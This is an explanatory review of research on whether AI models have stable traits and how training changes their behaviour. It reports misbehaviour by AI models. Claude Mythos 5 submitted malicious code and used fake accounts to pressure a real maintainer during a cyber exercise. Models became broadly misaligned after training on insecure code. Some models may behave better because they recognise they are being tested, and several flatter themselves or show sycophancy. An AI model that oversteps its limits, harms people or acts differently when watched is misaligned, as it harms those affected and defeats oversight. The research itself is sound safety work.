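*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's level of the trait, *b* is their response bias and *ε* is random noise. The value of *k* is +1 for a forward-worded item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. A high trait level therefore raises answers to forward-worded items and lowers answers to reverse-worded ones, while a positive bias raises both. If *F* is a respondent's average answer to the forward-worded items and *R* the average answer to the reverse-worded ones, the trait and the bias can be estimated separately:

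*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a scale from 1 to 5. Its neuroticism score would be 4 if a researcher used only forward-worded items, making it seem anxious, but 2 if they used only reverse-worded items, whose answers are flipped, making it seem calm. With both kinds, *F* and *R* are 4 and *m* is 3, so the estimated trait is 3 + 0 = 3, which is neutral, and the estimated bias is 4 − 3 = +1. Meyer and colleagues found that five of the 56 models they tested gave the same answer to every item of a 300-item Big Five questionnaire.

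The other models were less extreme, but bias still accounted for most of the differences between them. The correlation between agreement with forward-worded neuroticism items and agreement with reverse-worded ones was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. If noise is negligible, this correlation equals (*B* − *T*)/(*B* + *T*), where *B* is the variance due to bias and *T* is the variance due to the trait. Adding 1 and halving the result gives bias's share of their combined variance, which is 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across all five traits, the share was 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models.

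These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of each answer is bias. If developers had trained every model to be equally calm, bias would account for nearly all the differences even though the calmness was real. The trait estimates would then have clustered at the calm end of the scale, but Meyer and colleagues found them clustered near the middle.

The team also gave the models 24 measures of attitudes to risk, some of which were choices between gambles. The choices were no more trustworthy than the questionnaires. A model that favours option B looks reckless if B is always the riskier gamble, and seems to have no preference once the experimenter swaps the labels half the time. Across all 29 measures, the average correlation between items was 0.61 where few or no items were reversed, and close to zero where about half were. Someone who saw only the unbalanced measures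 would conclude that the models had very stable traits.

This bias probably doesn't explain the reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues reported. Their main questionnaire was nearly balanced, and a preference for high numbers makes answers to a balanced questionnaire look less consistent. The reliability more likely came from the descriptions of people that they put in front of the items.

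Commercial models had about half as much bias as models that anyone can download, but more than twice as much as the average person. Eagerness to please doesn't explain the bias, because some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing.

### Do models lack traits, or do the questionnaires miss them?

Questionnaires written for humans may not suit AI models, because items such as "I like to go to parties" assume a body and a social life. Meyer and colleagues therefore leave open whether models lack stable traits or need different tests.

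Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used a new questionnaire with 300 items about things that AI models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers formed five consistent groups, including guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated with these ratings at only 0.09. The raters did not agree perfectly, but their ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55.

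Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but this figure is very uncertain because it comes from 25 models. Self-described verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote. For guardedness, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded.

So human vocabulary was not the only problem. The real problem may be that the new items still asked models to rate themselves on a five-point scale. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies by describing a scenario and offering four responses, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the self-ratings.

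The same study provides the strongest evidence that models differ in ways a better test could detect. AI judges also rated the replies, and their ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.51 on average and 0.63 for guardedness. Evidently, some models do reply more cautiously than others, regardless of their self-descriptions. But AI judges are not a safe substitute for people. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to the user, self-descriptions correlated with the AI judges' ratings at 0.53 but with the human ratings at only 0.18, so a developer who relied on AI judges alone would have thought that the questionnaire predicted this trait.

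Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour instead of giving them personality scales. For example, they asked how often a model would abandon a correct answer in each of many school and university subjects when a user pushed back. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any subject. Across nine sets of tests and 12 model versions, the correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24.

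Even the better predictions were not specific to the model that made them. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the same test questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the answers predicted each model's own behaviour just as well (0.28). Other models' answers about themselves predicted it at least as well (0.35). Asking in the second person mainly made the answers more flattering. Models put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

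Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, found similarly favourable self-descriptions. They had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits and compared the results with ratings of fictional characters. One of the closest matches for GPT-5.0 was Data, the scrupulous android in *Star Trek*. Prama and colleagues contrast these self-descriptions with known failings of AI models, such as inventing facts and flattering users.

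Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn from text what AI assistants are generally like, but that nothing in their training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. A person asked whether she gives in easily can remember last week's argument, but a model normally starts each conversation with no record of the others. Giving models a record of their past behaviour helped a little (0.19). But a different model given the same record predicted their behaviour better (0.28), so the useful information was in the record.

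On tests of whether AI agents follow a company's rules, almost all of the reliable variation between situations was specific to the individual model, so the models had a good deal to get right about themselves. On tests of knowledge, by contrast, nearly all the models had difficulty with the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar cite several studies in which models' stated preferences predicted their behaviour in particular settings, so self-descriptions may work better for some purposes than for others.

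The case that models lack traits rests more on their behaviour than on their self-descriptions. In experiments by Meyer and colleagues, models' apparent preferences between gambles disappeared once the labels were balanced. Kocielnik and colleagues found that sycophancy in one conversation was unrelated to sycophancy in another. If a model's sycophancy depends on what it has just read, the model may have no lasting tendency for any questionnaire to measure.

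But the sycophancy result compares each model only with itself under different settings. Suppose one model gives way in roughly 60 per cent of cases and another in roughly 20 per cent, with small random variations around these rates. The correlation between conversations would be zero for each model, yet the first would reliably be more sycophantic than the second. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated their correlations within each model, so they could not detect this kind of difference.

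The evidence against self-descriptions is therefore much stronger than the evidence against traits. Self-descriptions have failed to predict behaviour when models answered human questionnaires, when they answered items written for AI models and when they were asked directly for a prediction. Outside observers, however, largely agree about how models differ. Researchers need records of what models do to find out whether those differences last across situations, as a trait must. Such records are also more useful to the hospital than self-descriptions. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour at 0.53, better than anything the model said about itself.

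## Do AI models behave consistently across situations?

A hospital could examine records of what an AI assistant has done rather than rely on its descriptions of itself. Many such records now exist, because researchers often test models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected records of 345,667 runs, or attempts at a task. They discarded runs that were incomplete, very short or by experimental versions of models. They then took at most 30 from each combination of model, type of task and harness, the software that passes a model its instructions, carries out its commands and returns the results. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses, on 12 types of task, including programming, office work and scientific research.

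Zhao and colleagues described each run by 318 features. A word-counting program supplied 107 of them, such as how often the model wrote "we". For the other 211, an AI model labelled every step of every run with a category such as planning, reasoning or executing a command. The researchers could use these labels to calculate, for example, how often a model made a new plan straight after evaluating its work.

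### Separating a model from its circumstances

A model that has mostly done programming may seem terse only because programming calls for short notes. Similarly, a harness that demands a plan before every command would make any model look like a planner. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues treated the value of a feature in each run as a sum:

value = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

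They first dropped every harness that only one model had used, because they couldn't separate its effect from the model's. They then estimated the effects of model, task and harness together, and subtracted those of the task and harness. They assumed that a task affects every model equally, so if programming makes one model terser and another chattier, the subtraction doesn't remove that difference.

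They then kept only the features that passed three filters:

1. *Stability within a task.* They split each model's runs on a type of task into two random halves. Across models and tasks, the averages of the two halves had to correlate at 0.7 or more, after a correction for the smaller samples.
2. *Consistency across tasks.* Models' averages on one type of task had to correlate with their averages on another at 0.3 or more, taking the mean over all pairs of tasks.
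3. *Differences between models.* At least 10 per cent of the variation between runs had to lie between models, not between runs of the same model.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first filter, 118 of those passed the second, and 79 passed all three. Zhao and colleagues then looked for groups of features that rose and fell together across models, and found six:

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | High scorers | Low scorers |
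|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, the Llama 3 models | The GPT-5 Codex models |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 |
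| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful remarks | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Often writes "not", "never", "all" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models are near the average |

Some of these names are misleading. A "responsible" model writes politely and as if working alongside the user, but it might still delete the user's files without asking. The first two factors are closer to descriptions of behaviour, but they depend on the AI model that labelled the steps. In a sample of 56 steps, it found planning in 22, while a human found it in 11. Their overall agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random labelling errors would make models look less consistent than they are. But if the labeller counted stock phrases like "Next, I'll" as planning, a model that habitually used them could appear to plan consistently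 even if it didn't.

### What the filters leave open

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have stable behavioural traits that hold across tasks. This is true of the 79 features they kept, but they chose those features partly for their consistency. A psychologist who recorded 318 habits and discarded the inconsistent ones would also find that people are consistent. A more informative result is that about a third of the features that were stable within a task (61 of 179) failed the filter for consistency across tasks. Someone who wants to predict a particular kind of behaviour needs to know whether it is like the features that passed or those that failed.

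Many of the behaviours that passed the filter did so by a wide margin. The share of a model's steps that involved planning correlated at 0.52 between one type of task and another, and its use of "we" correlated at 0.71. These correlations are far above the 0.13 that Mischel and Peake found among students, but Zhao and colleagues used an easier test. They followed the same behaviour from one task to another, while Mischel and Peake compared different conscientious behaviours.

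To check that no single type of task had produced the six factors, they removed each of the 12 types in turn and repeated the analysis. The planful and deliberate factors returned almost unchanged every time, with a similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means identical. The four factors based on wording were less stable. The analysis found exactly four again in only six of the 12 repeats, and the similarity for "absolutist" fell to 0.61 without the programming runs. This check shows that the same features tend to go together whichever type of task is removed, but it doesn't test whether a model that plans a lot on 11 types will also plan a lot on the twelfth.

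Single runs are harder to predict than averages, as single acts are in people. The limit is again a square root. If differences between models account for a share *s* of the variation between runs, even a perfectly known average for a model has a correlation of only √*s* with a single run. For the amount of planning, *s* is 0.24, so the correlation is at most about 0.49. The limit is about 0.70 for the use of "we" and 0.32 for the features that only just passed the third filter. These limits apply to runs drawn from the same mix of tasks, after the adjustment for task and harness.

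A model's profile also may not carry over to its successors. GPT-5.1 was the least planful of the 80 models, at 2.65 standard deviations below the average, but GPT-5.5 was 0.71 above it. The models' answers about themselves were no substitute for the records, since the six factors' correlations with self-reported Big Five scores averaged only 0.11 in absolute value.

### Changing the situation

Researchers can also keep the task the same and change the context. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a Big Five questionnaire after describing one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or one of six life events, such as a marriage or the loss of a job. Without these descriptions, scores barely changed over five repetitions. After being told it had recently divorced, GPT-4o-mini scored 11.6 points higher on neuroticism and 10.3 lower on extraversion, on scales with a maximum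 of 60. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 12 points lower on both conscientiousness and agreeableness.

These shifts are large, but the models were instructed to take the described situation into account. No model actually went through a divorce, so the new scores mainly show that the models played the part. Yu and colleagues also report that models react to life events far more strongly than people do, but their figures are hard to reconcile, because Claude's scores changed by double digits after the described divorce while the average coefficient for its reaction is only 0.071.

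A more useful comparison by Zhao and colleagues is between GPT-4o-mini on its own and the same model running in AutoGen, a framework for building agents. In several of the places, the conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points with AutoGen, but typically by about two without it. They subtracted the effects of harnesses such as AutoGen to describe the models themselves. A hospital buys a model and a harness together, so it should test the combination.

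*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) takes its idea from the situationists' experiments on people. The researchers put a morally irrelevant short story or picture in front of a moral choice. The stories described things like a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. Some of the choices were easy, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, while others were dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. The researchers recorded the probability that each of four models gave to each option, and averaged over both orders of the options so that a preference for answering "A" couldn't distort the results.

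In the dilemmas, the stories moved these probabilities by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, counting shifts in either direction. In the easy cases, unpleasant stories reduced the probability of the right action by 30 points in the worst-affected model, Llama 3.2 3B. Most of that drop came from having any extra text in front of the question, rather than from something like a bad mood. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most about 9 points more than neutral ones did, so neutral stories also lowered Llama's probability by at least 20 points.

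The content of the stories mattered more when models judged other people. Unpleasant stories raised by 48 points the probability that Gemma 3 4B would call an everyday action wrong, compared with no story, and by 53 points compared with neutral stories. With longer accounts of real disputes from Reddit, the shifts reached 28 points, but their direction varied from model to model. Instructions to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help.

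Three of the four models were small, and the effects were weaker in the larger GPT-4.1, so today's best models may behave much more consistently. The results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because a distractor can lower every model's score without changing which model scores highest, just as hurry can make every student less helpful without changing their ranking. The two teams also measured different things, and none of the six factors covers honesty, kindness or willingness to cause harm. A model could therefore plan in the same way on every task and still make moral choices that depend on what it has just read.

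### Assigning a trait in writing

Developers often try to make behaviour more predictable by describing a character in a model's instructions. This written persona is separate from the Assistant persona, which comes from training. A model given a cautious persona might have acted cautiously without it, so cautious behaviour alone doesn't show that the description worked.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK* with 40 short stories and drama scripts. They stopped each story a little over halfway through and gave one of six models a written persona for each main character, covering traits, relationships and goals. The model then acted out the rest. At each important decision, they also had the same model choose an action without the persona, given only the character's name, location and memories. An AI judge placed every action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose,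 or cross a line by means such as force or deception. Without seeing the action, the judge also decided which one or two neighbouring steps would fit the persona.

The results for 2,824 decisions were:

| Model | Action fitted the persona | Default also fitted it | Action fitted and differed from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 74% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 73% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 81% | 7% |
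| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 74% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 72% | 16% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 74% | 16% |

The first column overstates how well the personas controlled the models, because about three times in four the model's default already fitted the persona. When it didn't, five of the models followed the persona in 54 to 68 per cent of cases, and Gemini did so in 36 per cent.

The overlap between personas and defaults is probably somewhat exaggerated. A model with access to a character's memories can infer a good deal about how that character would act. Agreement was also fairly easy to reach, since the judge could accept two steps out of five and more than half of the personas' calls were for "press". But these problems affect the first column too, so they are no reason to think the personas had more influence.

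The models also tended to make characters act more mildly than their personas required. This happened in 3 per cent of cases where the persona required pressing, but in 20 per cent where it required crossing a line. Thirty-nine of the 40 original stories resolve their central conflict, while only seven of the models' 240 versions ended with a character achieving a goal. In one script, a secretary accepts a deal that will save her cousin, but none of the six models had her accept or refuse it.

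A model could know its persona without acting on it. One character's persona placed her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this perfectly in every interview during the story. But when the persona required her to use force, she backed down, as the model did without the persona. Across all the characters, interview scores were almost unrelated to how often the persona changed what a character did.

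Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, separated the influence of the model from that of the persona by rotating the same personas among different models on a simulated social network. A classifier could identify the model from the wording of the posts 92 per cent of the time and the persona 33 per cent of the time, the latter still about 14 times better than chance. In networks with two models, the model accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in comments per post and the persona for 9 per cent. With four models, the figures were 32 and 6 per cent. However, every four-model network included both the most and least popular models, which probably explains part of the increase. Comments also measure how other agents react to a post, so they are only indirect evidence about the behaviour of the agent that wrote it.

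Even a regular effect of a written trait may hold for only one model and one wording. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as high or low tolerance of risk, and measured how far a model's preference between two answers moved. They tested seven pairs of fairly small models, each pair being one model before and after further training. In one pair, OLMo-3, training strengthened most effects but weakened that of gender. Scaling the earlier effects by a separate multiplier for each attribute and kind of question therefore predicted answers to new questions slightly better than a single multiplier did. But when Zhou and colleagues applied one pair's multipliers to another, adjusting only their overall size, the predictions were worse than with a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Rewording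 the prompt also made old multipliers less useful, though changing only the examples in it often did no harm. A developer who finds that "cautious" works well should therefore test it again after changing the model or rewriting the instructions.

### What Claude Mythos 5 said and did

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most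 serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

The permissive set-up made this possible. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that such conditions help testers find out what a model can do, including whether people could misuse it for cyberattacks. But Mythos 5 did not overstep in the other 34 runs, so a prediction that it would overstep in any given run would have been wrong about four times in five.

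Broader tests had given little warning. Anthropic had earlier rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

AISI's researchers then recreated the exercise as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. If the model really believed this, the original attack might show poor judgement about what was real rather than a willingness to harm people. Inferring such a willingness would then be a mistake like the one Maria's colleague made when he concluded that she wanted to keep the refund.

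An excuse like this needs evidence beyond the attack itself, and one finding counts against it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This doesn't show what the model believed during an attack, because a direct question gives it different input. But its statements about harm predicted its behaviour poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

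XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised that they were being tested. If they realised this, their good record resembles Maria's record of reporting errors that an audit would have caught, and gives little reason to expect good behaviour when they see no sign of a test. Researchers could compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, although a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

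## Does training a trait into an AI model generalise predictably?

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a fairly small set of examples, usually to change how it behaves. The examples can cover only a few of the situations where the model will be used. A hospital might fine-tune an assistant on cautious answers about medicines, and need to know whether it will also be cautious about surgery, and whether the training has made it less honest or less kind.

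### What sort of character would say that?

Marks and colleagues offer a general way to answer such questions, the persona selection model. It treats the Assistant as one of many characters that a network can write, and post-training as the process that selects and refines this character. To predict a training example's effect, they ask what sort of character would give the example's reply to its message, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

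Suppose developers want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. They could train it to say either that it doesn't know of any instructions or that it can't discuss them. Both answers protect the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues therefore expect training on the first answer to make the assistant more likely to lie about other things.

One version of the idea treats each training example as evidence, in the way that Bayes' theorem does. If *c* is a character, *x* a message and *y* the reply, then:

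P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) · P(*c*)

A character gains weight if it was more likely than the others to give this reply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a helpful Assistant starts with 99 per cent of the weight and a malicious one with 1 per cent. The helpful one leaves an unannounced security hole in 1 program out of 100, and the malicious one in 50 out of 100. After one training example with such a hole, the malicious character has about 34 per cent of the weight, and after two it has about 96 per cent. But if the user had asked for a security hole, both characters would probably have supplied one, and the weights would hardly change.

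Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the next task, with heads for a maths problem about dice and tails for a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In similar tests, the same network before post-training usually gave the two about equal chances. Because the model was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's, either post-training had changed more than the Assistant, or the Assistant's preferences had affected what the network wrote for other characters.

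The most important claim for prediction is that understanding the Assistant's psychology lets us tell how it will act in unseen situations. For example, Marks and colleagues say that because Claude prefers not to answer harmful questions, we can predict that it would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them.

Another of their examples shows why the character may not account for all of an assistant's behaviour. Developers train an assistant to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to portray a character who knows and lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case every character is honest but the assistant still misleads its users, which a forecaster who had studied only the characters would not expect. Marks and colleagues also think that much heavier post-training could make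 their account less useful, although they did not notice this in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Training on insecure code

The best-known evidence for the persona account is emergent misalignment, first reported in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered, without comment, with code that contained a security hole. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code on more than 80 per cent of new programming tasks.

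The researchers did not expect the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions of this kind, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, according to an AI judge that scored how harmful they were. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. After fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 per cent of the time.

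Betley and colleagues compared these models with three others. They trained one on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure code, but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for purposes such as education. None of the three showed similar misbehaviour.

The third comparison is the most informative, because the code was the same. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention behind the reply matters, and the persona account explains why. Someone who puts a security hole in a stranger's program without saying so is probably malicious or incompetent, while someone who writes one on request is being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. Developers use the same idea in inoculation prompting. If they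 can't keep bad behaviour out of the training examples, they rewrite the user's messages to ask for it.

The persona account explains the direction of these results but not their size. It doesn't explain why four in five of GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable. The models trained on insecure code also usually still refused openly harmful requests, which is not what we would expect from a villainous persona. The finding surprised researchers in the field when it was first reported, and Marks and colleagues published their account a year later, so they were explaining a known result rather than predicting it.

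### Similarity to the training examples

Later experiments made the contrast between requested and unrequested code less clear. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retested GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code that users had asked for. The model misbehaved on unrelated questions when the researchers added wording from the training requests, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness, because instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could set off misbehaviour even when they meant the opposite.

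In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was instead bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. A developer who ran only the standard test would have concluded that the training was harmless.

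Dubiński and colleagues describe such models as having "conditional personas", which limit predictions in the same way as the if-then profiles of the children at summer camp. The persona account can accommodate these models if the network learned one character for fish and another for everything else. But a forecaster then needs to know which character a new situation will bring out, and nobody would have guessed that a fishing trip would bring out the harmful one without having seen the recipes.

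Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that similarity to the training data explains emergent misalignment better than an evil persona does. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its internal response to each of 822 messages that it could plausibly answer in a harmful way was from its average response to the training examples. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, distance and harmfulness had an average rank correlation of −0.73, so messages closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers. They calculated the correlations from average scores for groups of up to 20 messages at similar distances, so a single answer is probably harder to predict.

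They also tried instructing models to be evil. The correlation with distance was then close to zero on average (−0.08), and they conclude from this that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona. But the correlation varied widely among the four models, and was −0.66 in one, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in another. The effect of format is harder to explain by a persona. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as computer code instead of advice, training on it produced about half as much misbehaviour on average, although giving dangerous medical advice reflects just as badly on a person's character in either format.

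Still, distance predicts which questions will get harmful answers but doesn't explain why training on faulty code leads to praise for Nazis as well as more faulty code. The two accounts are compatible if fine-tuning creates a malicious character who appears mostly in situations like those in the training data.

Other researchers put more weight on damage to the network. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning a well-behaved model may also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network learned before. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can erode a network's ability to tell characters apart. When models trained this way answered questionnaires in character, they gave more extreme ratings and less consistent answers to repeated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a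 Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead supports the persona account with experiments on models' internal states.

The persona account doesn't seem to explain the effects of one kind of training. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on number sequences generated by a misaligned model. The second model could become misaligned too, even when the researchers had first removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. It isn't obvious what sort of character would write the remaining numbers.

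### Which characters the Assistant takes after

If the Assistant is one character among many, its traits might change when a network learns about other characters. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of short stories about human beings. In one set, half of the stories had a polite, helpful character who started talking about bees whenever someone told him not to do something, and the other half had a dismissive character who talked about crows instead. The researchers then held ordinary conversations with the Assistant and told it not to do something. It talked about the helpful character's creature in about 50 per cent of the conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent. These figures are averages over this version and a second one with the bees and crows swapped. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, it mostly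 took up the dismissive character's habit instead.

The Assistant also acquired traits that the stories only implied. In some stories, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narrator described signs of enjoyment, such as fingers moving eagerly to the keyboard. In others, the character's body language suggested dislike. When asked to choose between spreadsheet work and giving emotional support, the Assistant chose spreadsheets 66 per cent of the time after training on the first kind of story and 16 per cent after the second. Its preferences between logic puzzles and comforting films or books shifted in the same direction, though the stories mentioned neither.

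Harmful habits also spread this way. In another set of 6,000 stories, 100 showed a helpful adviser who began giving subtly dangerous advice after being insulted. A model trained on this set gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones.

A forecaster could use these results by asking which characters in the training data most resemble the Assistant, but it isn't always obvious what counts as a resemblance. The researchers also wrote stories whose characters differed only in their university, which appeared on objects such as sweatshirts and cups. The Assistant took up the habits of characters from places like Yale and MIT in 49.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 21.7 per cent for characters from places like the University of Northern Iowa. Its moral opinions also moved towards those of the characters from elite universities. Nobody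 had trained the Assistant to think of itself as a Yale graduate, and few people would have predicted these effects from talking to it.

*Story Imprinting* suggests that these findings complicate the persona account. If a user asks for a story and the model writes one about a man who talks about bees, the obvious character to infer is a storyteller, who need not share the man's habits. Pre-training is also unlikely to have included a character with a sudden interest in bees. The researchers propose instead that a behaviour carries over from one context to another when the model's internal states in the two are similar enough. This explanation fits the results, but it can't predict behaviour until someone can identify in advance which states are similar. The characters' manners mattered a great deal, but whether they were humans or AIs made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

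### The same trait in a new subject

Predictions are easier when a single trait spreads from one subject to another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five fairly small models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to be sycophantic about medicine or law. They then measured how often each model behaved in the same way on other subjects, such as cookery and home repairs. They found that the two rates follow a simple rule:

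Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ *α* + *β* · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The numbers *α* and *β* differ between pairs of subjects. If *α* were −0.5 and *β* were 0.7, for example, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31 per cent of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 90 per cent of the time, it would give unsafe advice about home repairs 65 per cent of the time.

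In each of the 14 main comparisons, one such line accounted for about 90 per cent or more of the variation among all five models. In a harder test, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. It typically accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy and 67 per cent in unsafe advice. Most changes to the training procedure, such as training for longer, moved a model along the same line. Models were about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the one in their training.

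These are much better predictions than psychologists can make about people. But someone has to measure both subjects in earlier models before drawing the line between them. The hospital could use this method to predict how a new model's unsafe advice about medicines will carry over to cookery if other researchers had already studied that pair. It couldn't make the same prediction for surgery if nobody had tested surgery.

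### From one trait to another

The hospital also wanted to know whether training for caution would change other traits, such as honesty. Such a change is called spillover, and Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, carried out the most direct test of whether anyone can predict it. They studied 24 traits, including agreeableness, narcissism, cooperation and sycophancy, in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the version of it from before post-training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised one trait at a time by four methods, though not every method suited every model:

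- written instructions to show the trait;
- eight examples of the trait at the start of the conversation;
- fine-tuning on 50 such examples;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out its own answers and training strengthens those that an AI judge scores highly for the trait.

After each change, the judge scored the model's answers for all 24 traits. Hunter and colleagues defined the spillover from trait A to trait B as

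*S*(A → B) = score on B after raising A − score on B before

where they measured scores in standard deviations, after a conversion that stretches differences near the ends of the scale. They left out the attempts that had failed to raise the intended trait. In the others, the average effect on another trait was typically about a quarter as large as the effect on the intended one.

They then tried to predict the spillover from fine-tuning in several ways:

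| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with the actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Written instructions to the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of no particular trait | 0.34 |
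| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' own forecasts | about 0.24 |

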